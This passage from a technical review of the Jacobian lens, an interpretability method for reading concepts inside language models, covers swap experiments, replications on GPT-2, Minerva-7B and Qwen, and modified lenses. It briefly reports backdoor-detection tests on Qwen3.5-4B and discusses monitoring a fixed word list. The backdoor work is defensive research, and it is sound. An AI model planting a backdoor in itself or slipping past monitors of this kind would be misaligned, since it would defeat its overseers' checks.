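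Swaps failed mainly where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The researchers measured this presence by the cosine similarity between the activation and the concept's J-lens vector, and this similarity predicted success well. Part of this relationship follows from how the swap works, because it changes the activation little when the original concept is barely present.

Gurnee and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the failures with number words. The model may calculate with small integers outside the J-space, in which case the lens correctly shows that these calculations don't pass through it. Or the model may represent small integers in directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for those words, in which case the lens has missed the relevant direction. The arithmetic example partly fits the first explanation, because swaps worked on the results 21 and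 42 but not on the numbers 4 and 17 in the prompt. But that example involved digits in a sum, while the sixteen-function test used number words in other contexts. Splitting independently built probes for small integers, as the researchers did for two-step facts, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

### Why errors matter more when changing an activation

An inaccurate J-lens vector can still rank the right word near the top of a readout, but as Nanda points out, removing that vector from an activation leaves part of the concept in place. Inaccuracy affects a swap twice, because the swap uses one inaccurate vector to remove a concept and another to add its replacement.

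Suppose an activation contains one unit of the source concept and none of the target. Suppose also that each J-lens vector has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the model's own direction for its concept, and that the vectors' erroneous parts are perpendicular to each other and to everything else. The table shows what the swap does to the two concepts, and its last column gives the length of the unintended change.

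| Swap | Source concept | Target concept | Unintended change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal strength | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Double strength | −0.28 | 1.28 | 1.36 |

At normal strength, more than a third of the source concept remains, so the model may keep its original answer. Doubling the swap fixes this but overshoots on both concepts, and the unintended change becomes larger than the original source concept. This matters only if later layers respond to those directions. It may partly explain why doubling the strength rescued some trials in the sixteen-function test but left almost half of them unsuccessful.

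On two-step prompts, the Jacobian lens was only modestly better than the logit lens at listing the hidden concept. But removing its vector for that concept changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing the logit lens's vector, and swaps using its vectors succeeded substantially more often in all three Claude models. A more accurate direction therefore seems to improve interventions more than readouts.

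### How much steering an answer withstands

Researchers can also measure how strong an intervention must be to change a model's answer. Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*. They hypothesized that a weak intervention would be enough when the model was unsure or wrong. They call the sensitivity of an answer to such interventions mechanistic uncertainty.

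For each question, they applied the lens to the last token of the prompt and found the word that ranked first most often across the last ten layers. They then steered those layers towards and away from that word along its J-lens vector. The steering strength was a fraction of the activation's length and rose from 0.01 to 0.50 in steps of 0.01. The causal robustness margin is the lowest strength that changed the meaning of the answer. A margin of 0.05 means that the answer changed when the added vector was one-twentieth as long as the activation at each layer.

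They tested versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 7 to 12 billion parameters on five question-answering datasets. Correct answers had larger average margins than incorrect ones throughout. On PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and things, Llama's average margin was 0.127 for correct answers and 0.043 for incorrect ones. A randomly chosen incorrect answer had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen correct one 56% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so the margin carries some information about correctness but is a weak detector of errors by itself.

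The margin adds most to self-consistency, a measure of how well ten sampled answers agree. For Gemma on the TriviaQA dataset, adding it raised the score from 0.653 to 0.752. The average entropy of the model's token probabilities, which takes far less computation than self-consistency, scored 0.783 without the margin and 0.808 with it. On medical examination questions, adding the margin to entropy or to the maximum token probability lowered the score for all three models.

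This overlap with token probabilities is unsurprising because Komanduri and colleagues' steering included layers near the end of the model, where steering along a word's J-lens vector mostly raises or lowers that word's output score. The margin may therefore largely measure how far the chosen answer leads the runner-up, rather than how stable the underlying reasoning is. Steering only in the middle layers would test the reasoning more directly. A comparison with random vectors of the same length, which the study doesn't include, would show whether the choice of concept matters.

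A training experiment comes closer to testing whether knowledge makes an answer more stable. Komanduri and colleagues trained the models on Wikipedia facts about some of the people and things in PopQA and left others out as controls. Llama's accuracy on the trained subjects rose from 11.1% to 55.4%, and its average margin rose from 0.042 to 0.060, while its margin on the control subjects fell slightly. Among the 427 questions that Llama newly answered correctly, the margin rose from 0.040 to 0.072. Gemma showed a smaller change in the same direction. In Qwen, however, the average margin rose by 0.018 for the trained subjects and by 0.016 for the controls, so most of the increase can't come from learning the specific facts.

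## Independent tests on GPT-2, Minerva and Qwen

Most of the evidence for the Jacobian lens comes from Anthropic's experiments on its own Claude models. Other people have since fitted the lens to open models, with less consistent results. In GPT-2, the lens predicted the model's output far worse than the simpler logit lens did. In Minerva-7B, an Italian–English model, it found hidden answers slightly more often than the logit lens did. In Qwen 3.6 27B, several of Anthropic's experiments gave similar results, but others failed. These differences come partly from the models and partly from what each test measured.

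### Predicting GPT-2's next words

A self-described beginner in interpretability compared the two lenses on the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). The 60 test prompts were not used to fit the lens. At each layer, the author recorded how highly each lens ranked the model's top prediction for the next token.

In the smallest GPT-2, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. Its median rank for the correct token was in the thousands in the early layers and between about 5 and 38 in the last two, while the logit lens's median rank stayed between 1 and 43 throughout. In GPT-2 medium, the author counts one of 23 layers as a win for the J-lens, but the median ranks there were effectively tied, at 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens.

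J-lens vectors reflect effects on later positions as well as the current one, so the author expected the J-lens to do better at predicting tokens further ahead. At layer 9 of the smallest model, however, it gave each of the five upcoming tokens a log probability 8 to 9 nats lower than the logit lens did, making each token thousands of times less likely. In GPT-2 medium, the gap was smaller for every token, at 5.0 nats for the nearest and about 7.2 for the last three. It grew from nearer to later tokens, which it had not done in the smallest model. The author nevertheless takes these results as a sign that the gap widens with model size.

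The author had rewritten the lens to run on an Intel Mac, so a coding error was an obvious possible explanation. Two checks make this less likely. When the author replaced the Jacobian with the identity matrix, the output matched the logit lens exactly, as the definition requires. The author also changed activations by tiny amounts, ran the network, and found that the results agreed with the computed derivatives to within a relative error of 8.4 × 10⁻⁷. Neither check covers the averaging step. *Silent Dissent* (2026), which applies both lenses to Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, reports a more complete check, in which its version of the fitting code and Anthropic's agreed to 10⁻⁸ on the same model.

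The author had fitted the lens on only 30 sequences, compared with Anthropic's 1,000. A second fit on 150 sequences still performed worse at all 11 layers, with median ranks that started above 11,000 and reached single digits only at the last layer. So too little data is unlikely to be the main cause, especially since ten prompts were enough to fit a useful lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

GPT-2 also suits the logit lens unusually well. The post *interpreting GPT* introduced the method based on observations of GPT-2. The method is less dependable on other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls it "often brittle", and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites evidence that it fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

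*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) compares the J-lens with the logit lens in models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly, and its examples show how much the comparison can vary. The prompt told each model to think of a specific sport without naming it. In a middle layer of one model, the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens listed punctuation fragments at about 0.001. In another model, Huginn-0125, the logit lens already gave the right word a low probability, and the J-lens mainly raised it. These examples are hand-picked, but they suggest that the J-lens helps most where a model's intermediate activations differ most from its final ones. That could explain why the J-lens adds little in GPT-2, but not why it does so much worse there.

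### Scores that reward common words and large numbers

Both lenses end with the same step, which adds a fixed bias to each token's score. In GPT-2, this bias correlated at 0.656 with the log of the token's frequency in a 300,000-token sample. A lens can therefore rank common tokens highly without extracting anything from the activation.

Suppose the correct next tokens for five prompts are the 1st, 3rd, 8th, 40th and 6,000th most common in the language. A fixed list of tokens sorted by frequency, which ignores the prompt, has a median rank of 8. A lens that analyses each activation and always ranks the correct token 20th has a median rank of 20, so it scores worse than the list.

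When the author subtracted the bias, the logit lens's median rank at the first layer went from 43 to 910, and the J-lens's went from 2,759 to 40,992. The J-lens still did worse at every layer, but much of the logit lens's apparent success in the early layers had come from token frequency. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so a random ordering would give a median rank of about 25,000. Noise alone wouldn't explain why the J-lens's rank of 40,992 was so much worse than that, so the lens was probably giving likely tokens systematically low scores.

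The author also tried to clean up the lens by keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in its matrix and setting the rest to zero. This version beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But its top five tokens were all filler, such as commas and spaces, and only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts. The entries that were kept traced back to two of the three dimensions in which GPT-2 is known to have extremely large activations.

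Suppose an activation is (100, x, y), where x and y vary between −1 and 1 depending on the prompt. If the remaining matrix entries mostly multiply the first number, the output is almost the same for every prompt. Such a lens can still score well if the tokens it always lists are common. The median rank alone would not have been enough to detect this problem, which the author found by reading the top tokens and counting how many changed between prompts.

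### Early positions in the average

The choice of token positions for fitting also had a large effect on the GPT-2 lens. Leaving out the first 16 positions of each sequence improved the J-lens's median rank, averaged over the early layers, from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out the first 32 improved it to 408. The J-lens still performed worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. The rank was still improving sharply at 32 and the author tried no higher values, so the best setting may lie beyond 32.

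Early positions can distort the average because many models develop unusually large activations at the first few tokens, which later tokens attend to heavily regardless of content. Early positions also get disproportionate weight because the lens averages over pairs of source and target positions. In a 128-token sequence, the first position is the source in 128 pairs and the last in only one. The first 16 positions, an eighth of the sequence, are the source in 23% of all pairs, and the first 32 are the source in 44%.

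Gurnee and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in Sonnet 4.5 from leaving out the first several tokens, so the problem may be specific to certain models. Still, excluding early positions is an easy precaution. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) leaves out the first 16 positions when fitting lenses for Qwen and Llama models, and Nanda left out the first four for Qwen 3.6 27B because their activations were unusually large.

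### What a lens should be good at

Anthropic's own results on next-token prediction agree with those for GPT-2. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the J-lens was the worst of three lenses at predicting Sonnet 4.5's next token. Through most of the network, its output was further from the model's actual prediction than the logit lens's output was. The tuned lens was the best, as expected, since it is trained for this task. Gurnee and colleagues call the J-lens's poor result "a feature rather than a defect", because they want the lens to show intermediate concepts.

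On the spider prompt, a lens that lists "spider" but not the answer, "8", halfway through the model describes the activation correctly. It still fails a test of next-token prediction, while a lens that listed "8" instead would score very well.

A broken lens also predicts the next token badly, so a poor score isn't evidence for the method either. The J-lens needs a test that it could pass only by finding the right concepts. Gurnee and colleagues built one from six sets of prompts. Answering each prompt required a known single-token concept that was in neither the prompt nor the answer. They counted a concept as found if it was among the lens's top k tokens at any layer, and combined the results for a range of k values into one score.

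The J-lens came first on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step facts and word associations, but substantial for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and misspelled words. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing in the association and poetry prompts. It is biased towards the next token, which was a full stop or a line break at the tested position in those prompts, so it had little chance of listing the concept.

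Nobody has reported a test of this kind on GPT-2, and one may be hard to design. Nanda advises using only questions that the model can answer without written reasoning, and the smallest GPT-2 presumably answers few two-step questions. It may therefore have had few intermediate concepts for the lens to detect. The test on later tokens is closer to the lens's definition, but it covered only the next five tokens, and in ordinary text many of those are grammatical words. The choice of test can explain much of the J-lens's poor result on GPT-2, but it can't explain a ranking worse than chance.

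Even on Anthropic's test, correcting for the different coordinates of earlier layers seems to explain little of the advantage. A lens that considers only the effect on the current token already makes that correction. But Nanda points out that such lenses did only slightly better than the logit lens in Anthropic's measurements, and that most of the remaining gain came from including future tokens. A model may represent a concept long before saying it, as in the Michael Jordan example, so a method that considers later tokens is more likely to find it.

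The measurements may understate the value of the correction. According to Nanda, the Anthropic researchers found that even the current-token version gave better readouts than the logit lens in earlier layers. The score would not reflect this because it counts a concept as found if it is listed at any layer. If the logit lens misses a concept in the middle of the model, it may still list it in a late layer, where it works well.

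### A possible cause, and the cost of running the lens

A separate engineering study of GPT-2 medium also found that the J-lens predicted the next token worse than the logit lens. The study suggests this happened because the averaged Jacobian amplified its strongest directions about ten times as much as the part of the residual stream that passes through unchanged, and these directions gave too much weight to grammar and punctuation. When the study replaced J with J + λI, where I is the identity matrix, the lens's score rose at all layers as λ increased. At layer 12 it reached 0.294, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens.

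Some of this improvement is automatic. When λ is very large, J hardly matters, and the final normalisation removes the factor λ, so the J-lens turns into the logit lens. Any lens that starts out worse than the logit lens will therefore improve to match it. Only the modified lens's margin over the logit lens, 0.019 at one layer of one small model, suggests that J contributed useful information. Some of the study's comparisons used only 32 samples.

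The study's measurements of fitting time and sampling error are more informative. Fitting a lens on 100 prompts took 40 minutes on a single L4 graphics processor. The sampling error shrank with the square root of the number of prompts, but it was about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20, so layer 4 would need about 16 times as many prompts to match layer 20's sampling error. More prompts can't remove the error from replacing nonlinear layers with a linear map.

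Once the lens is fitted, the computation needed for a reading depends mainly on how many tokens the lens has to score. The table gives the extra computation for each token GPT-2 medium generates, relative to the model's own.

| Tokens scored | Layers read | Additional computation |
|---|---|---|
| Entire vocabulary | 1 | 17% |
| Entire vocabulary | 5 | About 90% |
| Entire vocabulary | All 24 | About 400% |
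| 1,000 chosen tokens | 5 | Less than 2% |

Multiplying an activation by J takes little computation. Comparing the result with all 50,000 or so rows of the unembedding takes about 49 times as much. This ratio is lower in large models, because they are much wider while their vocabularies are only a few times larger. Someone monitoring a fixed list of words can avoid scoring the entire vocabulary by calculating the words' J-lens vectors in advance. Each word then needs only one dot product per layer.

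A short list, however, needs raw scores instead of softmax probabilities. The softmax makes the probabilities of the listed words add up to 1, so if the list contains only words about violence, one of them will look likely even when the user asks about the weather.

### Qwen 3.6 27B

*A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* includes the broadest of these replications. Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, ran it with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, using an advance draft from Anthropic. They wrote new test prompts suited to Qwen's abilities.

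| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Multilingual prompts | Reading and swapping concepts both worked |
| Misspelled words | Replicated |
| Word associations | Low scores, but related words ranked well |
| Naming a chosen item | Swaps had a weak effect in the expected direction |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Two-step facts | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
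| Poetry and arithmetic | Failed |

The result for two-step facts at first looked weak but positive. As a control, the team also swapped the answer directly. This worked better overall than swapping the intermediate concept, and about as well in some of the prompts Nanda examined. The Qwen result therefore doesn't rule out that the intermediate concept's vector simply overlaps with the answer's. The depth comparison made that explanation unlikely in the Claude models.

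Nanda attributes this result to easy questions with closely related pairs, and suggests that experimenter error or the weaker model caused the failures in poetry and arithmetic. These explanations are plausible, but he proposed them after seeing the results. Harder questions with unrelated pairs would test the first explanation. An arithmetic test would be particularly useful because Claude's arithmetic results were among the hardest to explain without intermediate steps.

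The team's readout scores also call for some caution, because they are harmonic means of the ranks, which give very good ranks a great deal of weight. If a lens ranks the correct concept first on one prompt and 1,000th on three others, the harmonic mean is about 4, although the median is 1,000. The measure is useful for testing whether a lens sometimes finds the right concept, but it is a poor guide to how reliably the lens does so.

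Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens, some of which express a whole phrase. In ambiguous text, such as a line of poetry or a crossword clue, the J-lens often listed tokens meaning "what does this mean" or "this sentence". The team suspected the model was working out how to interpret the text. When they steered away from these tokens, the model recognised puns, rhymes and wordplay less often. For example, it answered a joke about boiled eggs being "hard to beat" with advice on their nutritional benefits.

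This evidence is preliminary because the team chose two prompts per category on which these tokens were prominent and used the strongest steering that still left the output coherent. Ablating the same directions had little effect, which weakens the case that these tokens help the model interpret the text. Ablation tests whether the model needs a direction, while pushing the activation the opposite way can disrupt the model in other ways.

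### False premises in Minerva-7B

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) tested whether a model can represent the right answer while accepting a false one. A false version of each of 25 facts was presented to Minerva-7B-Instruct in five ways. One prompt for each fact presupposed the falsehood while asking about something else, such as the population of "London, capital of France". The others asserted it more openly, for example by citing an invented source. The model made 29 errors on the 125 prompts, 18 of them when the question presupposed the falsehood.

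For each error, Davide and Collovà checked whether the true word appeared among the top ten tokens of a J-lens fitted on 100 sequences, then repeated the check with the logit lens. The last two columns follow from their totals and the number of prompts on which the lenses disagreed.

| Depth | J-lens | Logit lens | J-lens only | Logit lens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–35% | 14 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| 35–61% | 23 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
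| 61–94% | 25 | 21 | 4 | 0 |
| 94–100% | 17 | 15 | 2 | 0 |

The J-lens found more true words in every range, but the differences are small. In the 61–94% range, which Davide and Collovà consider Minerva's workspace, the J-lens found four words that the logit lens missed, and there were none the other way round. If the two lenses were equally good, a split this one-sided would occur one time in eight (p = 0.125). The difference also depends on the cut-off. The J-lens ranked the four words 8th or 9th, and the logit lens ranked them between 17th and 21st. If the cut-off were 25 instead of ten, the J-lens would still find 25 words, but the logit lens would find the four it had missed, which would remove the J-lens's lead.

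Finding the correct answer in the list also doesn't show that the model has identified it as correct. For a question about the Mona Lisa, the J-lens listed several painters 16% of the way through the model's layers, and the model may associate the painting with all of them. Counting how often equally plausible but wrong names reach the top ten would help to separate association from knowledge, but Davide and Collovà don't report this count for either lens.

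For the 25 errors in which the J-lens had found the true word, they next removed the J-lens direction for the false word throughout the 61–94% range and let the model answer again. They compared the results with those for three control directions.

| Direction removed | Answers corrected | Answers made worse | Answers changed in any way |
|---|---|---|---|
| False word | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 7 |
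| Unrelated word | 0 | Not assessed | 3 |
| True word | 0 | Not assessed | 12 |

Removing the direction for the false word corrected eleven answers and the controls corrected none, which is strong evidence that this direction matters. But the controls are less informative than they look. Removing the direction for the true word was unlikely to help the model say that word, and in a separate check on 116 correct answers, it made the true word disappear from 99. The other two controls changed far fewer answers than the main intervention did. Removing the direction for another prominent word in the prompt would be a better comparison, because it might disturb the answers more.

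The corrections could also occur simply because the model can no longer output the false word and outputs its next candidate instead. This would require the true word to be a strong candidate, but the model need not have recognised the statement as false. The result also may not extend to other kinds of misleading question, since 18 of the 25 prompts used the framing that presupposed the falsehood.

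Davide and Collovà first used an automatic check that looked for the true word in the answer. It wrongly counted as corrected answers that were already correct, answers that named the right person in a false statement, and answers that had become worse. Two human annotators therefore rated answers from the main intervention and the random control without knowing which was which. In the main cases, they agreed on whether an answer had been corrected 84% of the time, but on the finer five-level rating only 68% of the time. For the other two controls, the zeros come from the automatic check alone. They are probably correct, because the check mostly erred by counting too many corrections.

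A linear probe trained to tell true premises from false ones gave a different result. It reached 77% accuracy at 32% of the depth, but removing its direction from the 61–94% range corrected none of the 25 answers. Davide and Collovà conclude that information can be easy to decode without controlling what the model says. Their experiment supports this. However, the comparison with the J-lens is uneven, because the probe detects falsehood in general, while the J-lens direction belongs to the specific word the model has to replace.

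The logit lens provides a fairer comparison, because it also has one direction per word. Removing its direction for the false word restored the true word in 12 of 25 answers, compared with 13 for the J-lens by the same automatic count. This result contradicts *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, which claims that the logit lens is mostly useless for interventions. It also differs from Anthropic's results, in which J-lens directions had clearly larger effects than logit lens directions.

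The choice of layers may explain the difference. In Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that the two lenses' vectors for the same token were almost perpendicular in the first third of the model. Their cosine similarity rose to about 0.7 by layer 58 and approached 1 near the end. If Minerva is similar, Davide and Collovà removed directions from the layers where the two lenses differ least. Repeating the experiment at 35–61% of the depth would show whether the Jacobian finds a better direction where the lenses differ more.

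## Modified lenses and what they reveal about the average

The Jacobian lens weights every pair of source and target positions equally, uses ordinary gradients, applies the same matrix in every context and has one direction per vocabulary token. Later versions change these choices, and comparing them with the original shows how much each choice matters.

An averaged lens can be wrong for three reasons. The first is sampling noise. The average covers a limited number of prompts, so lenses fitted on different texts differ, and using more prompts reduces this error. The second is cancellation, as in the earlier example where a direction raised a word's score by 0.8 in one context and lowered it by 0.8 in the other. More prompts would not fix this, because the average really is zero. The third is that a concept may have no token of its own, in which case even a perfectly measured average has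 no direction for it.

Sampling noise is probably the least serious of these problems, at least in the middle layers. Ten prompts were enough to produce a useful lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Gurnee and colleagues report that varying the number of prompts did not change their qualitative results. Most of the modified lenses address other problems, including the error of treating a nonlinear network as linear.

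### Which positions dominate the average

In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan and colleagues treat the lens as an approximation to a function f, which takes an activation h and returns the average final-layer state at the current and later positions. A single Jacobian approximates f near one activation, whereas the best linear approximation across all activations has the least-squares slope W*. By Stein's lemma, the averaged Jacobian equals W* if activations are normally distributed. Otherwise the two differ by

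W* − J_l = average of (f(h) − mean of f) · r(h)ᵀ

Here r(h) is the difference between the gradient of the activations' log density and the same gradient for a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. Even W* leaves some error, because a linear map can't exactly match a nonlinear function. In Qwen3-8B, both errors shrank as the layer approached the output, which is consistent with the poor readouts in early layers.

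The formula for the total error adds the squared error of an output to the squared size of a difference between matrices. These have different units and are comparable only if the matrix difference is weighted by the covariance of the activations. The trend across layers is therefore more informative than the totals.

A lens closer to W* isn't necessarily better, either. Yan and colleagues count any gap between the regression slope and the average derivative as bias, but in the earlier Mars example that gap kept the lens from skipping ahead to the answer.

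They also measured how strongly each position affects each later one. They define the energy of a pair of positions as

E_l(t, t′) = ‖∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t‖²

A small share of the pairs held most of the energy, especially in later layers. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or a near neighbour, a pattern Yan and colleagues call short horizons. Others involved a few positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones. Yan and colleagues call these sparse concepts, but an early token that later tokens attend to regardless of content could produce much the same pattern.

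Energy is a squared quantity, but the lens averages the Jacobians themselves, so the same-position Jacobians can hold most of the energy without making up most of the average. The concentration of energy therefore doesn't by itself show that the lens mainly reads what the model is about to say. Suppose that in a 128-token prompt, each of the 128 same-position Jacobians is 50 times as large as each of the 8,128 Jacobians for later positions, and that all of them point in the same direction. The same-position Jacobians then hold 97.5% of the energy but contribute only 44% of the average.

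To correct this, Yan and colleagues averaged only the pairs with the most energy. They fitted each version on the same 200 passages and tested it on the six kinds of prompt from Anthropic's evaluation. Their concept score counts the combinations of layer and position at which a hidden concept is among the top ten tokens. Their next-token score counts how many consecutive layers, back from the end of the model, have the actual next token in first place.

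| Pairs in the average | Concept score | Next-token score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.71 | 0.94 |
| Top 50% by energy | 18.60 | 0.98 |
| Top 20% | 22.14 | 1.00 |
| Top 10% | 22.00 | 1.00 |
| Top 1% | 16.45 | 0.98 |
| Same position only | 17.07 | 1.00 |
| Later positions only | 15.02 | 0.63 |

Keeping the top 20% raised the concept score by 18%. Multilingual prompts account for about two-fifths of this gain, while the score for two-step facts fell slightly. Yan and colleagues regard the discarded pairs as noise. If they are right, the gain should shrink when both lenses are fitted on more prompts. If it persists, the discarded pairs must distort the average systematically.

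The last two rows are relevant to the claim that the lens reads what a model might say later. Without any same-position pairs, the lens kept 80% of its concept score, so its directions also reflect effects on later tokens. On two-step facts, later positions alone scored 16.75, about the same as the full average, while same-position pairs alone scored 13.28. On arithmetic, same-position pairs scored higher, at 12.75 compared with 6.24 for later positions.

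However, "later" includes the very next token, so these results don't show whether the readout reflects what the model might say much later. Fitting a lens only on positions at least 20 tokens apart would test this.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested a lens using only the current position, and their qualitative results held, although Nanda attributes most of the original lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to later tokens. Yan and colleagues' concept score is higher for concepts that appear in many places, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's.

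### Changing the backward pass

The R-lens keeps the average over all positions but changes how each Jacobian is calculated. Nanda and two colleagues introduced it in *R-lens: Making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026). Its formula is

R_l = average of ∂̃h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

where ∂̃ stands for the backward pass of relevance patching, including its rule of halving the result where an MLP multiplies two signals. The model's outputs don't change.

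Ordinary gradients describe small changes, but the J-lens multiplies them by the entire activation. Suppose a layer squares its input and turns 2 into 4. The gradient at that point is 4, and multiplying it by the input gives 8, twice the true output. Halving the gradient gives the correct result. With ten such layers in a row, the ordinary gradient would overstate the output by a factor of 1,024, but halving the gradient at each layer would still give the exact output.

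In a real model, much of the signal passes through the residual stream unchanged, so errors grow far more slowly. The final normalisation also removes any error that scales all directions equally. But signals that pass through different numbers of MLPs accumulate different errors, which can change the ranking of tokens. The errors should be largest for early layers because the most processing comes after them.

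Blank and colleagues compared the two lenses on two-step facts, multilingual prompts, word associations, misspelled words and poetry. They measured how often the hidden concept was among the top ten tokens, averaged over layers. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest standard model or in the smallest mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. The R-lens did better in every other model, and its lead grew with model size. Its lead was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters.

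That last result should be read with some caution. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the accompanying release on Hugging Face, the team tried several R-lens settings for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and kept the one with the best readouts. The J-lens had no comparable settings. For standard models, however, the R-lens used the same rules throughout, and both lenses used the same 25 prompts.

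In individual readouts, the two lenses can differ greatly in early layers. For a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens listed "Japan" at the word "sushi" from layer 2, while the J-lens listed it only from layer 14. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. The early R-lens readouts also contained far fewer tokens unrelated to the prompt than the J-lens readouts.

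Blank and colleagues conclude that early layers contain concepts the model could put into words, but that the J-lens misses them. This is the best evidence so far that the blank early readouts are partly caused by the lens. But "sushi" and "Japan" often occur together, so their vectors may overlap before the model has worked anything out. We can't distinguish this overlap from a concept the model has retrieved by looking at a readout alone.

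Their ablation experiment helps answer this question. On 30 two-step questions, they removed the hidden concept's direction at the second-to-last token of the prompt and sampled eight answers to each question. In nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the corresponding J-lens or logit lens direction. When they limited the removal to the first half of the layers, the same was true of all but the two smaller mixture-of-experts models. Removing R-lens directions for unrelated words would show how much of the drop in accuracy is specific to the concept.

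The R-lens leaves the gradients of the attention blocks unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues tested roughly the opposite change by holding attention patterns constant when they computed the Jacobians. An activation could then affect later tokens through the information attention copied from it, but not by changing which tokens they attended to. Their qualitative results also held with this change, so their lens doesn't seem to depend heavily on shifts in attention.

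### Weighting contexts differently

A better backward pass can't recover an effect that really does have opposite signs in different contexts. The J++-lens, which Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey developed, tries to reduce this problem by averaging similar activations separately. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes how they construct it:

1. At each layer, sort the activations from ordinary text into eight clusters of similar vectors.
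2. Compute a separate average Jacobian for each cluster, using the relevance-propagation backward pass.
3. Choose a positive or negative weight for each of the eight matrices, so that the combined lens lists the hidden step on a set of labelled questions that the model answers correctly.

For a question about the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood, for example, the lens should list "heart". The final matrix is

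J_l⁺⁺ = w₁J_l,1 + w₂J_l,2 + … + w₈J_l,8

This would be the original lens if it used ordinary gradients and weighted each cluster by its share of the positions. Clusters that produce incoherent readouts receive small or negative weights.

The earlier two-context example shows what this can achieve. Suppose the clusters separate the two contexts and the fitted weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

| Matrix | Score for A | Score for B |
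|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Context 2 | −1.2 | 1.0 |
| Equal weights | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The new weights rank A first in both contexts, which corrects the original lens's error in context 1 but introduces an error in context 2. The J++-lens uses its clusters only during fitting and then applies a single matrix everywhere, so it can give more weight to the more informative contexts but can't capture an effect that changes sign between contexts. Capturing such an effect would require selecting the matrix based on the activation.

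Fitting the weights to labelled questions also makes a readout weaker evidence that the model uses the hidden steps it lists. The original lens lists such steps without being fitted to do so. The J++-lens has only eight weights per layer, so fitting is unlikely to make it list concepts the model doesn't represent, but the lens should still be tested on questions unlike those used for fitting.

In backdoor-detection tests on Qwen3.5-4B, the J++-lens beat the J-lens in 11 of 12 settings when both decoded changes in the model's weights. The J++-lens was fitted on 64 passages and the J-lens on 300, so more data can't explain the difference. The modified backward pass may not explain it either, because Qwen3.5-4B is the smallest standard model in the R-lens release, and the R-lens had no advantage in the smallest model tested. The clusters and the labelled questions are therefore likelier causes.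 But decoding weight changes is a different task from reading activations, so this inference is tentative.

### Concepts that need more than one token

None of these changes gives the lens a direction for a concept that spans several tokens. If "photo" appears in a readout, it might stand for a photograph or be the start of "photoperiodism", organisms' response to day length. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) give a similar example from Llama-3.1-8B in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*. They asked the model to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", the model should first represent the concept of a black hole, but the J-lens could list only "black", which ranked eighth.

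Adding the vectors for "black" and "hole" is a poor way to represent "black hole" because the sum ignores word order and would be the same for "hole black". The phrase's meaning may also have little to do with the separate words.

The template lens uses a list of words and phrases prepared in advance, each with its own direction t_c at every layer. It scores them by their cosine similarity to the activation:

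score(c) = h · t_c / (‖h‖ ‖t_c‖)

The version for Qwen3.6-27B in the Hugging Face release has 13,174 entries, including "ice cream" and "New Zealand", and a second version adds 557 phrases. Both versions can identify only the concepts on their lists. The oracle lens avoids this restriction by using additional models trained to describe activations in free-form phrases, but it takes much more computation to prepare.

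Gong and colleagues propose a cheaper method, Concept Lens, which uses single-token readouts as clues:

1. Take tokens from the J-lens ranking, such as "black", as possible first tokens. Show the model the original prompt and let it complete each token into a phrase.
2. Insert each phrase into a fixed text that asks the model to remember the concept and then states that Paris is the capital of France. Average the activations over the sentence about Paris, after subtracting their usual values. Only the phrase varies, so the resulting vector v_C should represent it.
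3. Find a vector v at the layer of interest that has nearly the same effect on the final layer as v_C, by minimising ‖J_s v − J_c v_C‖² + λ‖v‖². Here J_s and J_c are the lens matrices for the layer of interest and for the layer that supplied v_C, and λ limits the size of v.
4. Carry v and the activation to the final layer with J_s, and rank the phrases alongside single tokens by how closely their directions match the activation's.

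To check step 2, they took 500 words that are single tokens in all five of their models and split each into two pieces, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". The J-lens vector most similar to the one derived from the two pieces belonged to the original word in 98.0–99.8% of cases, compared with at most 66.8% when they used the vectors of the pieces themselves.

The main test used 2,400 prompts that each described a multi-token concept indirectly. The table averages the results over the five models, which have 8 to 70 billion parameters. A success at any layer in the middle band counts, and that band was chosen in advance for each model.

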